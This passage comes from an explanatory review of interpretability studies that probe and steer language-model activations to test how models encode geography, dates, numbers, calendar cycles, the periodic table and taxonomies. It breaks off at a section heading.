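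The activations contain some information about where places are within their countries. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Barenholtz then removed everything in the activations that a linear model could predict from the country label and trained a new probe on the remainder. Its overall R² was about zero, but the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53 because the new probe was no longer fitted to differences between countries. The same procedure for historical figures gave a correlation of only 0.13 within centuries.

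A failed hold-out test doesn't prove that a model has no map. Training a probe favours whatever features reduce its training error most, and country labels do this so well that the probe may give little weight to a weaker direction that would have worked for a new continent. Longitude is also hard to fit with a straight line. In a model that represented the Earth as a globe, Alaska would be next to Siberia, but a linear probe trained without the Americas would have no data showing that longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees between them. However, the probe also failed on latitude, which doesn't wrap around.

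The evidence therefore suggests that Llama 2 7B sorts places well by country, with some order within countries and between neighbours. There is little evidence that it uses a single pair of axes that works across the globe. This is fairly close to Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales, from large regions to small ones, and represents each place as a mixture of the nearest points. Barenholtz thinks word statistics could account for much of the sorting, but notes that models larger than 7B, which the study didn't test, may do better on held-out continents.

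### Does the model use its map?

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence that the model uses the information their probes found. They searched for single neurons whose input weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probes. A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward step, and its input weights define a direction in the activations. One neuron in Llama 2 7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They then gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended "was written in 19", and fixed this neuron at a series of values. Fixing this one neuron changed the decade the model predicted for each of the three works they tried, a song, a film and a book.

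They also set single neurons to zero and recorded where the model's predictions of Wikipedia text got worse. For one of the "space neurons", the ten passages whose predictions worsened most were all about climate, such as the classification of a tropical savanna. For another, the word to be predicted was "Europe" in five of the ten passages. So the model uses these neurons. However, a neuron that helps to predict climate may correlate with latitude only because climate does, and one that helps to predict "Europe" may only indicate the continent.

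In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested the spatial directions in two small models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). Nonlinear probes did consistently better than linear ones on these models, unlike on Llama 2. The researchers trained a probe for latitude and longitude, then used it to adjust the activation of a city's name to move the probe's prediction towards or away from the city's true location.

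Their first test used a separate classifier they had trained to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's final layer. Its accuracy rose when they moved the activations towards the true location, fell when they moved them away, and didn't change when they added random noise. When they moved Tokyo to Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its answer.

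The second test used GPT-Neo's own predictions. The prompt gave a city and its administrative district, followed by "is located in the country of", and the researchers changed the activation at the twelfth layer in 80 small steps. Moving it towards the true location raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do, so better coordinates could help only slightly, whereas removing the spatial information could do great harm.

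The two interventions weren't the same size, however. Each step follows the gradient of the probe's error, and for a linear probe with squared error the gradient is proportional to the error that remains. The error e therefore changes as follows:

towards the true location: e → (1 − c)e

away from the true location: e → (1 + c)e

Here c is a small number that depends on the step size and the probe's weights. If c is 0.05, 80 steps towards the true location reduce the error to about 2% of its original size, while 80 steps away from it multiply the error by about 50. A push that large might ruin the model's answers for reasons unrelated to geography. The random noise in the first test controlled for this kind of damage, but Chen and colleagues report no such control for the second.

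Asking about the country is also a problem. If the probe's directions are partly made of country labels, then pushing Tokyo's activation towards Tokyo's coordinates also strengthens whatever marks it as Japanese, and we can't tell which change affected the answer. A better question would depend on coordinates but not on country, such as which of two Japanese cities is further north.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, uses the experiment to illustrate the kind of intervention its argument calls for. It notes that both models had only learned to predict text, without the later training on human feedback that chatbots receive. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for linear directions for the positions of objects in a scene. This differs from geography because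 the prompt supplies the positions, so the model doesn't have to recall them.

### Shifting a birth year

The clearest causal results are for numbers such as birth years. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied six numeric attributes from Wikidata: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each attribute, they sampled 1,000 popular entities and asked Llama 2 13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?"

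Researchers have used partial least squares to analyse models' activations. This method finds a few directions along which the activations vary most strongly with an attribute, such as a date or size, and predicts the attribute from an entity's position along them. Principal component analysis ignores the attribute when choosing directions, so it usually needs many more of them to predict the attribute as well.

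Heinzerling and Inui trained their probes to predict the number the model gave as its answer, which may differ from the true value. R² was at least 0.79 for every attribute except elevation, where it was 0.43. For birth year, seven directions gave an R² of 0.91. Two or three directions were usually enough to reach 80% of the best score. When the researchers shuffled the answers among the entities, the method found nothing useful.

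They then intervened. Rather than copy in an activation from another prompt, they added a multiple of one direction to the entity's activations:

h′ = h + αu

Here u is the direction and α sets the size and sign of the push. They applied it over five layers and up to four tokens, and scaled α to run from −1 to 1, which covered the range of positions they had seen in training. These are some of the answers that Llama 2 13B gave:

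| α | Karl Popper's birth year | Population of Zittau |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| 0 (no change) | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.4 | 1957 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

The birth year moves in the right direction throughout, with some jumps and plateaus. The population given for Zittau, a German town, soon rises to that of China and then to that of the whole Earth. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model favours numbers that occur often in its training text.

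The best direction for reading a value isn't always the best one for changing it. The birth years in the table come from the fifth direction the method found. The first direction was the most closely associated with birth year, but pushing along it gave a more erratic series, which fell to 1619 and then rose to 1888 as the push got stronger.

To measure how steady the effect was, they calculated the rank correlation between α and the model's answer for 100 held-out entities per attribute. A rank correlation is 1 if one quantity always rises with the other, however unevenly. The average was 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. It was 0.90 for the year a person's working life began, an attribute they added later. Elevation is surprising because it was the hardest attribute to predict from the activations but among the easiest to shift. Longitude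 was easy to predict but hard to shift. This may be partly because longitude wraps around, so a steady increase in α doesn't have to produce a steady change in the answer.

The interventions also had large side effects. Pushing along the birth-year direction changed the answers about a person's year of death, with a rank correlation of 0.68. That might be reasonable, since someone born 50 years later probably died later too, but other attributes also changed. In Llama 2 7B, the average side effect was 0.53, nearly as large as the average intended effect of 0.65. The gap between the two was more than twice as wide in the 13B model. Heinzerling and Inui think the smaller model may use shared directions that mean something like "small" or "large", which it turns into a year or a population depending on the question, but they hadn't tested this. If they are right, an intervention that shifts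 a birth year might be acting on the size of the number in the answer rather than on anything the model has stored about Karl Popper.

### Even or compressed spacing

Numbers can be in the right order without being evenly spaced. On an evenly spaced line, the distance from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the distance from 10 to 100. On a logarithmic scale the two distances are equal, so large numbers are squeezed together. Psychologists have proposed that people's intuitive sense of number is compressed in this way.

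AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for this compression in six models. Their prompts contained a few random numbers, each repeated after an equals sign, and ended with a new number and an equals sign. They chose numbers close to powers of ten, took the activation at the last equals sign, and projected it onto the first principal component. They then fitted the distance between each power of ten and the next with the formula

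distance = α · βⁱ

where i counts the powers of ten and α is a constant (not the α of the interventions above). Even spacing gives β = 10 and logarithmic spacing gives β = 1. A value below 1 means that the numbers are even more compressed than on a logarithmic scale.

The six models had β values between 0.54 (Pythia 2.8B) and 1.33 (Llama 3.2 1B), all much closer to logarithmic than to even spacing. In five of the six, the first component also put the numbers in nearly the right order, with rank correlations above 0.9. Llama 3.1 8B had a rank correlation of only 0.41, and its β of 1.14 is hard to interpret because the numbers hardly form a line.

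The compression was weaker with partial least squares. Values of β ranged from 1.15 to 14.87, with Llama 2 7B at 2.62. AlQuabeh and colleagues explain that this method is fitted to predict the numbers themselves, so it favors a direction that makes their spacing more even. Principal components don't have this bias. The same caution applies to ordinary linear probes, which can score well on unevenly spaced values.

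The length of the numbers might explain some of this, because larger numbers often take more tokens. In a control test, the researchers used random strings of letters of matching lengths. In Pythia and Mistral 7B, the strings also formed an ordered line, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in both and β of 0.53 and 0.60, so length alone can produce an ordered, compressed line in these models. Length is a weaker explanation for Llama 2 7B and GPT-2 Large, where the strings gave rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.11. In all six models, the first component accounted for more of the variation among numbers than among strings.

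Zhu and colleagues had reported in 2025 that linear probes fit the plain values of numbers better than their logarithms. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that both findings can be true. A logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so a linear probe can recover values from it even though the whole curve bends. A third possibility is that models represent each digit separately on a circle, as Levy and Geva found. The plan for *Weber's Law* was to look for such repeating patterns if its smooth curves fitted badly, with an R² below 0.20. All of them scored above 0.68, so this analysis wasn't done. But there could still be a smaller repeating pattern on top of a smooth curve that fits well.

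### Why populations are harder than birth years

AlQuabeh and colleagues also applied partial least squares to about 1,000 real birth years and populations from Wikidata. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between the true values and positions along the direction they found was 0.84 for birth years and 0.63 for populations. They suggest that the correlation is lower for populations because populations change over time, sources disagree about them, and writers often approximate them. A birth year is usually the same in every text that mentions it.

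This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit their own results for Llama 3.2 1B, where the correlation was 0.62 for populations and only 0.03 for birth years. The smaller model may not have learned the birth years in any orderly way, particularly the earlier ones, which the researchers describe as unstructured. Conflicting results from two models aren't enough to show that birth years are generally easier.

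The range of values also matters. Most well-known people were born within a few centuries of each other, while populations run from a few hundred to more than a billion. A method that minimises squared errors will mainly fit the largest values. An error of 10 million for India, less than 1% of its population, counts over 12,000 times as much as predicting 100,000 for a town of 10,000. Training on the logarithm of population would remove most of this imbalance and make the comparison with birth years fairer.

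Birth years are a poor test of logarithmic spacing. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 1700 to 1850 is only about 8% longer than from 1850 to 2000, so linear and logarithmic spacing are almost indistinguishable. Populations would be a much better test, but AlQuabeh and colleagues found them too poorly ordered to measure their spacing reliably.

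## What do weekdays, months and the periodic table show?

Weekdays and months run in a cycle, unlike places on a map or dates on a timeline. The chemical elements have both a linear and a cyclic order, because atomic number rises steadily while chemical properties repeat. These domains are tiny compared with Gurnee and Tegmark's tens of thousands of places, but their order is exact, and a researcher can ask a model to calculate with it. For example, someone who knows the order of the months can work out which one comes six months after August without having memorized the answer.

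### Rings for days and months

Before 2024, most researchers looked for features that lie along a single direction, such as one along which birth years increase. Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need two or more directions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation of its axes splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other. For example, on a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, a point with x = 0.6 must have y = 0.8 or −0.8.

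Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, so they didn't have to choose a topic in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they found rings of weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had rings for weekdays and months.

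Luck is unlikely to explain why the twelve months appear in the right order, though it might explain the weekday ring on its own, since the researchers looked at several planes. The rings may still come from regularities in how people write about days and months, as *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues.

### Questions that need a sum

Engels and colleagues then gave models prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". They combined each day of the week with each interval from one to seven days, for a total of 49 prompts, and built 144 prompts for the months in the same way.

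| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

To work out which day is two days after Monday, a model has to recall Monday's place in the week and count forward two places, returning to the start if it passes the end. The prompts therefore test calculation as well as recall. They also allow more precise interventions than simple factual questions do. If a researcher replaces the model's internal representation of Monday with that of Thursday, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday, and every other interval gives another prediction to check. A model may have memorised some of the 49 answers, such as the day after Monday, so the prompts don't completely separate calculation from recall.

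GPT-2 has the rings but answers at about the level of chance, so a ring in the activations doesn't mean a model can calculate with it. The two larger models could do many of the calendar sums but failed when Engels and colleagues wrote the same kind of problem as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

To test whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their rings, the researchers intervened at the token for the day or month:

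1. They reduced the activations at that token to their first five principal components.
2. They trained a linear probe to send day k to the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7).
3. To change Monday into Thursday, they constructed an activation that the probe would place at Thursday's point. They set everything the probe doesn't read to its average over all the prompts.
4. They ran the rest of the model and compared the score of the new answer with that of the old one.

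The averaging in step 3 removes other traces of Monday that the model might use. The researchers never copied an activation from a Thursday prompt, so the only information about Thursday they supplied was its place on the circle.

In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, and usually better than swapping all five components. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new weekday's score was on average 2.58 higher than the old weekday's, which makes the new weekday roughly 13 times as probable as the old one. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

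The probe's good fit is weak evidence for a ring, because the probe has five weights per coordinate and only seven days to fit. But the ring also appears without a probe, in plots of the first two principal components at many layers. The autoencoder's plane worked nearly as well for the intervention, with an average difference of 2.01. It was also more robust, since using the layer-8 plane at layer 6 gave a difference of 2.32, while the ordinary probe from layer 8 had almost no effect there.

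### From August to February by way of 14

Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are the basic unit of computation in these tasks. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 (August is the eighth month) to get 14 and then converting 14 into February, rather than by moving six steps around the circle.

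The researchers located the sum by training sets of at most 16 directions so that swapping them between two prompts would change the answer in a predicted way. The starting month and the interval both reach the last token before layer 18, and the feed-forward step in that layer combines them.

Then they swapped activations between different tasks. When they took the relevant part of the activation for "6+8=" and put it into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. On months questions, this worked about as often as the model answers correctly without any intervention. They also moved the sum from a months question into an addition prompt. The model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never answered with a month.

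The result of this second swap is hard to reconcile with a clock. On a ring of twelve months, the sums 3 and 15 are the same point, March, but the model output 3 for one and 15 for the other. Feucht and colleagues also found that the activations at this stage contain cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal arithmetic, rather than cycles of 7 for weekdays or 12 for months. A ring for the answer doesn't appear reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25, although the answer begins to emerge by layer 18.

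The method explains some of the model's mistakes. For intervals within a single cycle, most errors come from questions that run past the cycle's end, such as two months after December. For longer intervals, such as twenty months after October, the model often answers wrongly. Yet when the swap came from a months prompt the model had answered wrongly, the addition prompt still produced the correct sum 63% of the time (30 in this example). In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month, here June.

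The interventions by Engels and colleagues still show that changing the point on the ring changes which day the model starts from, but they don't show that the model rotates the ring to reach its answer. Combining the two studies requires some caution, since Mistral 7B may calculate differently from Llama 3.1 8B, and the wording of the questions affects the results. When Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "what day is three days after Friday?", it got 92% right for weekdays and 82% for months. In the earlier study, the closely related Llama 3 8B got 59% right for weekdays and 99% for months.

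### Nothing between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues noticed that the activations for days of the week mostly sat in seven clusters around a circle, one for each day, and wondered whether the gaps represented times in between. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the activations for the early phrase lay a little towards Sunday and those for the late phrase a little towards Tuesday, which they took as a sign that the circle represents continuous time.

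In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the test with exact times. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock times and all seven days. Early and late hours shifted the activation in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Words unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. The model represents the hour along a different direction, at 88 degrees to the plane of the ring.

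An intervention confirmed that the small shifts have little effect on the predicted hour. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", Gupta and colleagues pushed the activation for Wednesday along the ring towards a neighbouring day, and the predicted hour barely changed. They then took the direction that separates late from early hours, removed the ring's part from it, and pushed the activation equally far along what remained. This changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

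They also moved an activation around the whole ring at a constant speed at layer 2. Later layers changed little when the activation was near a weekday and a lot when it was between weekdays. In 32,799 excerpts of web text ending in the name of a day, the activations fell into the same seven clusters whatever came before the name. So the weekdays lie in the right order around a ring, but a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday doesn't stand for Monday night or anything else the researchers could identify.

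### Fifty elements, layer by layer

The periodic table has a richer order than the week. Atomic number rises by one from each element to the next, while the group (the column) repeats, so magnesium is below beryllium and above calcium. Lei and Cooper first described their study of the elements in a preprint in February 2025 and published a revised, peer-reviewed version, *Do Llamas understand the periodic table?*, in October (Lei and Cooper, 2025).

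Three Llama models, with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters, completed sentences about the first 50 elements, hydrogen to tin. The list stops there because the smallest model sometimes got facts about heavier elements wrong. For each attribute, 11 phrasings of an incomplete sentence gave 550 activations at each layer for the 50 elements, all taken at the last token. A second set of 11 phrasings used questions instead.

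Lei and Cooper trained linear probes at every layer for five numerical attributes: atomic number, atomic mass, electronegativity, period and group. R² was already high in the middle layers and sometimes higher there than at the end. It could hardly have reached 1 in any layer, because even the vectors that the output step uses for the numbers 1 to 50 don't lie exactly on a line. A linear model fits them with an R² of 0.98.

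Group and period are numbers, but they are also categories, so Lei and Cooper could train probes to pick the right category as well as to estimate a value. The two kinds of probe gave different pictures of the middle layers:

| Probe's task | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a numerical attribute (R²) | High | High |
| Pick the exact period (accuracy) | About 0.7 | About 1.0 |
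| Pick the exact group (accuracy) | About 0.6 | About 1.0 |
| Metal or non-metal (accuracy) | Similar to the final layers or better | High |

Most of the probes' mistakes in the middle layers were near misses, such as putting silicon in group 13 or 15 instead of 14. Lei and Cooper conclude that the middle layers represent these attributes continuously and that later layers sharpen the boundaries between categories. The high accuracy in the final layers is less informative than it looks, because the model is about to output the group number and the probe only has to read it off.

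Tokenisation can also greatly change these scores. Accuracy for groups stayed below 0.4 in Llama 2 7B but exceeded 0.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, although the probes that estimated a value did about equally well on both. Llama 2 splits numbers into digits, so the answer starts with "1" for group 1 and groups 10 to 18, which contain 32 of the 50 elements. A probe on an activation that mainly encodes the next digit would distinguish these groups poorly.

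Prompts phrased as questions gave lower R² than prompts that led straight to the answer, and the gap widened in the later layers for 12 of the 15 combinations of model and attribute. After a question, the model usually starts its reply with a word such as "The". The late layers seem to be preparing to output that word, and the probe recovers less information about the element from them.

All these scores may be somewhat too high. Lei and Cooper describe five-fold cross-validation on the activations, but it is unclear whether they split the data by element.

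### Recalling a group when the prompt asks for a number

A model asked for magnesium's atomic number doesn't need to mention that magnesium is in group 2. In a preprint, Lei and Cooper tested whether the model's activations contain the group anyway. They trained two probes to predict an element's group, one on prompts that asked for the group and one on prompts that asked for the atomic number. The probes did equally well through the early and middle layers, but in the later layers, the R² of the probe trained on atomic-number prompts fell well below the other's.

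The journal version extends this to six pairs of attributes that have no direct linear relationship. It also adds a third condition, in which the probe reads the activation at the element's name, before the prompt has mentioned any attribute. About halfway through the layers, an attribute was easier to find after a prompt about a different attribute than at the bare name. Beyond about 60% of the way through, as expected, it was easiest to find after a prompt about that attribute, harder at the bare name, and hardest after a prompt about a different attribute.

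The probe can't be relying on a simple correlation between atomic number and group, because a straight line through the atomic numbers of these 50 elements explains almost none of the variation in group. So the activation seems to contain some information about the group. This information may be part of a general description of magnesium that the model builds whenever the name appears, whatever the question. That would also explain why the information fades later, when the model is selecting the number to output.

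Lei and Cooper call this indirect recall. Their probes show that the group is readable, but not that the model uses it to find the atomic number. Their intervention gives more direct evidence about whether it does.

### Building magnesium from the other 49 elements

Lei and Cooper intervene with the method that Engels and colleagues used for weekdays, but improve it by leaving out the element they want the model to produce and constructing its activation from those of the other elements. For magnesium, they proceed as follows.

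1. Take the activations of the other 49 elements and reduce each to 30 principal components, x.
2. Choose a set of coordinates f for the elements, and fit a linear map from activations to coordinates: Wx + b ≈ f.
3. Average the 49 reduced activations to get x̄.
4. Compute a predicted activation for magnesium from its coordinates f₀:

x̂ = x̄ + W⁺(f₀ − (Wx̄ + b))

5. Expand x̂ to full size and insert it at the last token of "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element".
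6. See which number the model outputs.

W⁺, the pseudo-inverse of W, gives the smallest change to x̄ that makes the map output magnesium's coordinates. The prompt in step 5 doesn't name an element, so if the model answers 12, the answer must have come from the inserted activation.

Lei and Cooper did this in Llama 3.1 70B, at layer 20 of 80. Earlier layers gave larger errors, and beyond about layer 30 the model began to output words instead of numbers. They chose the layer by tracking the error for one set of coordinates, the radial spiral described below, so layer 20 may suit the spiral better than the shapes they compared it with.

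The coordinates are where the periodic table comes in. One candidate is a spiral staircase:

(cos θ, sin θ, r), with θ = 2πg/18

Here r is the atomic number, which gives the height, and g is the group, which gives the direction from the central axis. The 18 groups divide the circle into steps of 20 degrees.

| Element | r | g | θ | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beryllium | 4 | 2 | 40° | (0.77, 0.64, 4) |
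| Magnesium | 12 | 2 | 40° | (0.77, 0.64, 12) |
| Aluminium | 13 | 13 | 260° | (−0.17, −0.98, 13) |
| Argon | 18 | 18 | 360° | (1.00, 0.00, 18) |
| Potassium | 19 | 1 | 20° | (0.94, 0.34, 19) |

On the spiral, magnesium lies directly above beryllium, which is in the same group. Aluminium is only one step higher than magnesium but on the far side of the spiral. Argon and potassium, which are at opposite edges of a printed periodic table, are neighbours on the spiral, 20 degrees apart. The radial spiral multiplies the first two coordinates by r, so it widens as it rises, and magnesium moves out to (9.19, 7.71, 12).

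The linear map can stretch or tilt the coordinates, so their units don't matter, and any stretched or tilted version of the spiral gives exactly the same predictions. The experiment therefore tests which quantities, such as the cosine and sine of the group angle, help describe the activations, but it can't determine the exact shape the activations form.

### How good is the evidence for a spiral?

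In both versions of the study, Lei and Cooper report that over 70% of the answers for the two spirals were within 2 of the true atomic number. They took this as a sign of spiral structure in the model, a finding that appears in the abstract of the journal version. Other papers have since repeated it. For example, *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) cites the spiral as something researchers have shown.

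The preprint by Lei and Cooper gives results for ten conditions:

| Condition | Coordinates | Answers within 2 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radial spiral | (r cos θ, r sin θ, r) | 72% | 0.82 |
| Spiral | (cos θ, sin θ, r) | 70% | 0.76 |
| Radial spiral with period as height | (r cos θ, r sin θ, p) | 62% | 0.67 |
| Spiral with period as height | (cos θ, sin θ, p) | 60% | 0.51 |
| Plain grid | (r, g, p) | 48% | 0.81 |
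| Flat radial spiral | (r cos θ, r sin θ) | 40% | −0.14 |
| Straight line | r | 38% | 0.89 |
| Spiral with shuffled angles | (cos θ, sin θ, r) | 20% | 0.64 |
| Line with shuffled atomic numbers | r | 10% | 0.01 |
| Radial spiral, prompts about plain numbers | (r cos θ, r sin θ, r) | 48% | −0.49 |

With 50 elements, each one counts for 2 percentage points. The radial spiral got 36 elements within 2 and the ordinary spiral 35, which is too small a difference to show which is better. The standard error of a share q is √(q(1 − q)/50), which for 70% is about 6.5 points. The ordinary spiral's lead of 22 points over the plain grid is about 2.3 times the standard error of the difference, if we treat the two results as independent. That is moderately good evidence, though it would be stronger if Lei and Cooper had compared only these two shapes. The ordinary spiral's lead over the straight line is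 clearer, at 32 points.

R² gives a different ranking, with the straight line first and the spiral behind even the plain grid, because it penalises large errors heavily. If the R² values cover all 50 elements, they imply that the 31 answers off by more than 2 on the straight line were typically off by about 6. The ordinary spiral had only 15 such answers, but they were typically off by about 13.

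Lei and Cooper prefer the share of answers within 2 because the distances between the model's vectors for number tokens are small when the numbers differ a little, but erratic at larger gaps. The vector for 10 is closer to the one for 40 than to the one for 21, so an error of 30 may be no worse for the model than an error of 11. This is a fair argument against R², but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 2 instead of 0 or 5, and another limit might change the ranking.

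The large misses could even be evidence for the spiral. Neighbours in the same column of the table are mostly 8 or 18 apart in atomic number. If the model confused magnesium with calcium, the angle would be right and only the height wrong. A typical miss of 13 is compatible with this pattern and with many others, so testing this explanation would require checking which elements the wrong answers correspond to.

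The strongest evidence comes from comparing the three rows of the table that contain atomic number. The straight line, which uses atomic number alone, gets 38% of answers within 2 of the correct atomic number. Adding the correct angles raises this to 70%, while adding shuffled angles lowers it to 20%, so extra coordinates don't help by themselves. The model's activations contain something that follows the angle, and the model can use it when it produces an atomic number. Only one shuffle is reported, which leaves some doubt about the exact size of the effect, but a 50-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

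It is much less certain that the spiral reflects knowledge of chemistry. In the last condition, Lei and Cooper replaced the elements with the numbers 1 to 50, using the prompt "In numbers, the Arabic numeral for number". They describe the result as poor and use it to argue that the spiral reflects knowledge of the elements. But 48% of these answers were within 2 of the correct number, as many as for the elements on a plain grid and more than for the elements on a straight line. Random answers would score about 10%. The coordinates of a periodic table therefore describe ordinary numbers fairly well too.

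One reason is that, for 39 of the 50 elements, the group is the remainder when the atomic number is divided by 18 (with 18 in place of 0). Tin, for instance, has atomic number 50, which leaves a remainder of 14, its group. The rule holds for hydrogen and for every element from aluminium onwards, but not for the 11 elements from helium to magnesium. For most of the data, then, a model could match the spiral by counting in eighteens, without representing groups at all.

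Models represent numbers with cycles, and Feucht and colleagues found a cycle of 20 among those in Llama 3.1 8B. Over the numbers 1 to 50, a cycle of 20 stays close to a cycle of 18, with a correlation of nearly 0.9 when the two are best aligned. Lei and Cooper note that other work on numbers found cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 but no prominent cycle of 18, and they take this as support for a chemical origin. But if Llama 3.1 70B also has a cycle of 20, their method could detect it as an approximate cycle of 18.

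A control could separate the two explanations by using the same spiral but computing the angle from atomic number alone, as θ = 2πr/18 and perhaps also as θ = 2πr/20. With 18 steps to the turn, the 39 regular elements would stay where they are, but magnesium would move from its place above beryllium to 240 degrees, right beside aluminium. If the model's activations reflect the periodic table, the angle based on group should do better than the angle based on atomic number, and its advantage should be largest for the 11 elements from helium to magnesium. None of the ten conditions makes this comparison.

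## How do models represent categories within categories?

A taxonomy places categories inside one another, whereas the periodic table gives each element one group and one period. In a taxonomy of animals, for example, owls belong to the category of birds. Most facts about birds are also true of owls, so a model that has stored "owls are birds" and "birds lay eggs" could infer that owls lay eggs, even if its training data never stated this. Researchers call this inheritance. It has exceptions, such as penguins, which can't fly even though most birds can.

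A taxonomy has several levels, so researchers can test whether a model that distinguishes birds from fish also distinguishes owls from robins. The number of links between two entries is a rough measure of how far apart they are. An owl is two links from a robin (up to "bird" and down again) and four from a trout, so mistaking an owl for a robin is a smaller error than mistaking it for a trout.

### WordNet

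Most of these studies take their categories from WordNet, a database of English that George Miller described in 1995. It groups words into sets of synonyms and links each set to a broader one, its hypernym, so a researcher can automatically list everything under "bird" or "animal".

Klubička and Kelleher (2023), in *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, built a test of nearly half a million items from these links. They joined the vectors of two words, such as "north" and "direction", and trained a small neural network to pick the more general word. The vectors came from word2vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one vector based on the words that appear near it. With vectors trained on ordinary text, the network scored 0.92 for word2vec and 0.93 for GloVe, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

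The training and test sets shared no pairs, but they could share individual words. A probe could therefore learn that "direction" is usually the general term and get new pairs right without comparing the two words. A control with random vectors scored 0.50, but it would detect this shortcut only if each word kept the same vector throughout, and the score suggests that the vectors changed.

WordNet lists "crane" as both a bird and a machine, but a single vector has to represent both meanings. It also lists "dog" under both canine and domestic animal, so it isn't strictly a tree. To address these problems, Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, dropped words with more than one meaning among their candidates and chose one parent for each entry to make the tree as deep as possible.

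Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, defines categories by their attributes, which lets a category have more than one parent. A bird of prey, for example, can belong under both "bird" and "predator". Each attribute, such as "can fly", divides the space of activations in two, and a category is the region on the side of each boundary where its attributes hold. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so the labels used to test this come partly from GPT-4o, which Xiong used to propose attributes and decide which things have them.

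Some WordNet categories are also too technical for most people to use. Under "animal" it has "chordate", "aquatic vertebrate" and "invertebrate", where a reader might expect fish or insects. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), Park, Choe and colleagues used WordNet for their main test. For their illustrations, they asked ChatGPT for lists of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects, and checked the lists by hand.

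### How a category becomes a vector

Park and colleagues studied the last step of a model, which turns the final activation h into a score for each token. The model has a fixed vector g for every token in its vocabulary, and the score is a dot product (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results):

score(word) = h · g(word)

These token vectors are weights, so they are the same for every prompt. Adding a vector v to h changes each word's score by v · g(word). The researchers wanted to know which v, if any, represents "animal".

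The researchers require that adding the animal vector makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else. It mustn't change the odds between two animals, because a vector that favoured owls over trout would be a mixture of "animal" and "bird". The odds between two words stay the same only if their scores rise equally, so every animal word must have the same dot product with the animal vector. With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a dot product of 0. The researchers then set the vector's length so that animal · g(word) equals animal · animal for every animal word, which means that the animal words extend exactly as far in the vector's direction as the vector itself.

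They treat "bird" in the same way. The difference bird − animal is the refinement, which separates birds from other animals. Adding the animal vector must leave that distinction alone, so the two have to be perpendicular:

animal · (bird − animal) = 0

By the same reasoning, fish − bird is perpendicular to animal. The theory also predicts that sibling categories (those with the same parent) have similar vectors, since the bird and fish vectors both contain the animal vector. Several siblings form the corners of a shape, such as a triangle for birds, fish and mammals.

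A model's scores don't determine whether two vectors are perpendicular, because stretching all the token vectors in some direction and shrinking the activations to match can change the angles between vectors while leaving every score the same. Park and colleagues therefore whiten the token vectors first, which means shifting and stretching them until their variance over the whole vocabulary is the same in every direction. The predicted right angles disappear without this step.

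### An example in three dimensions

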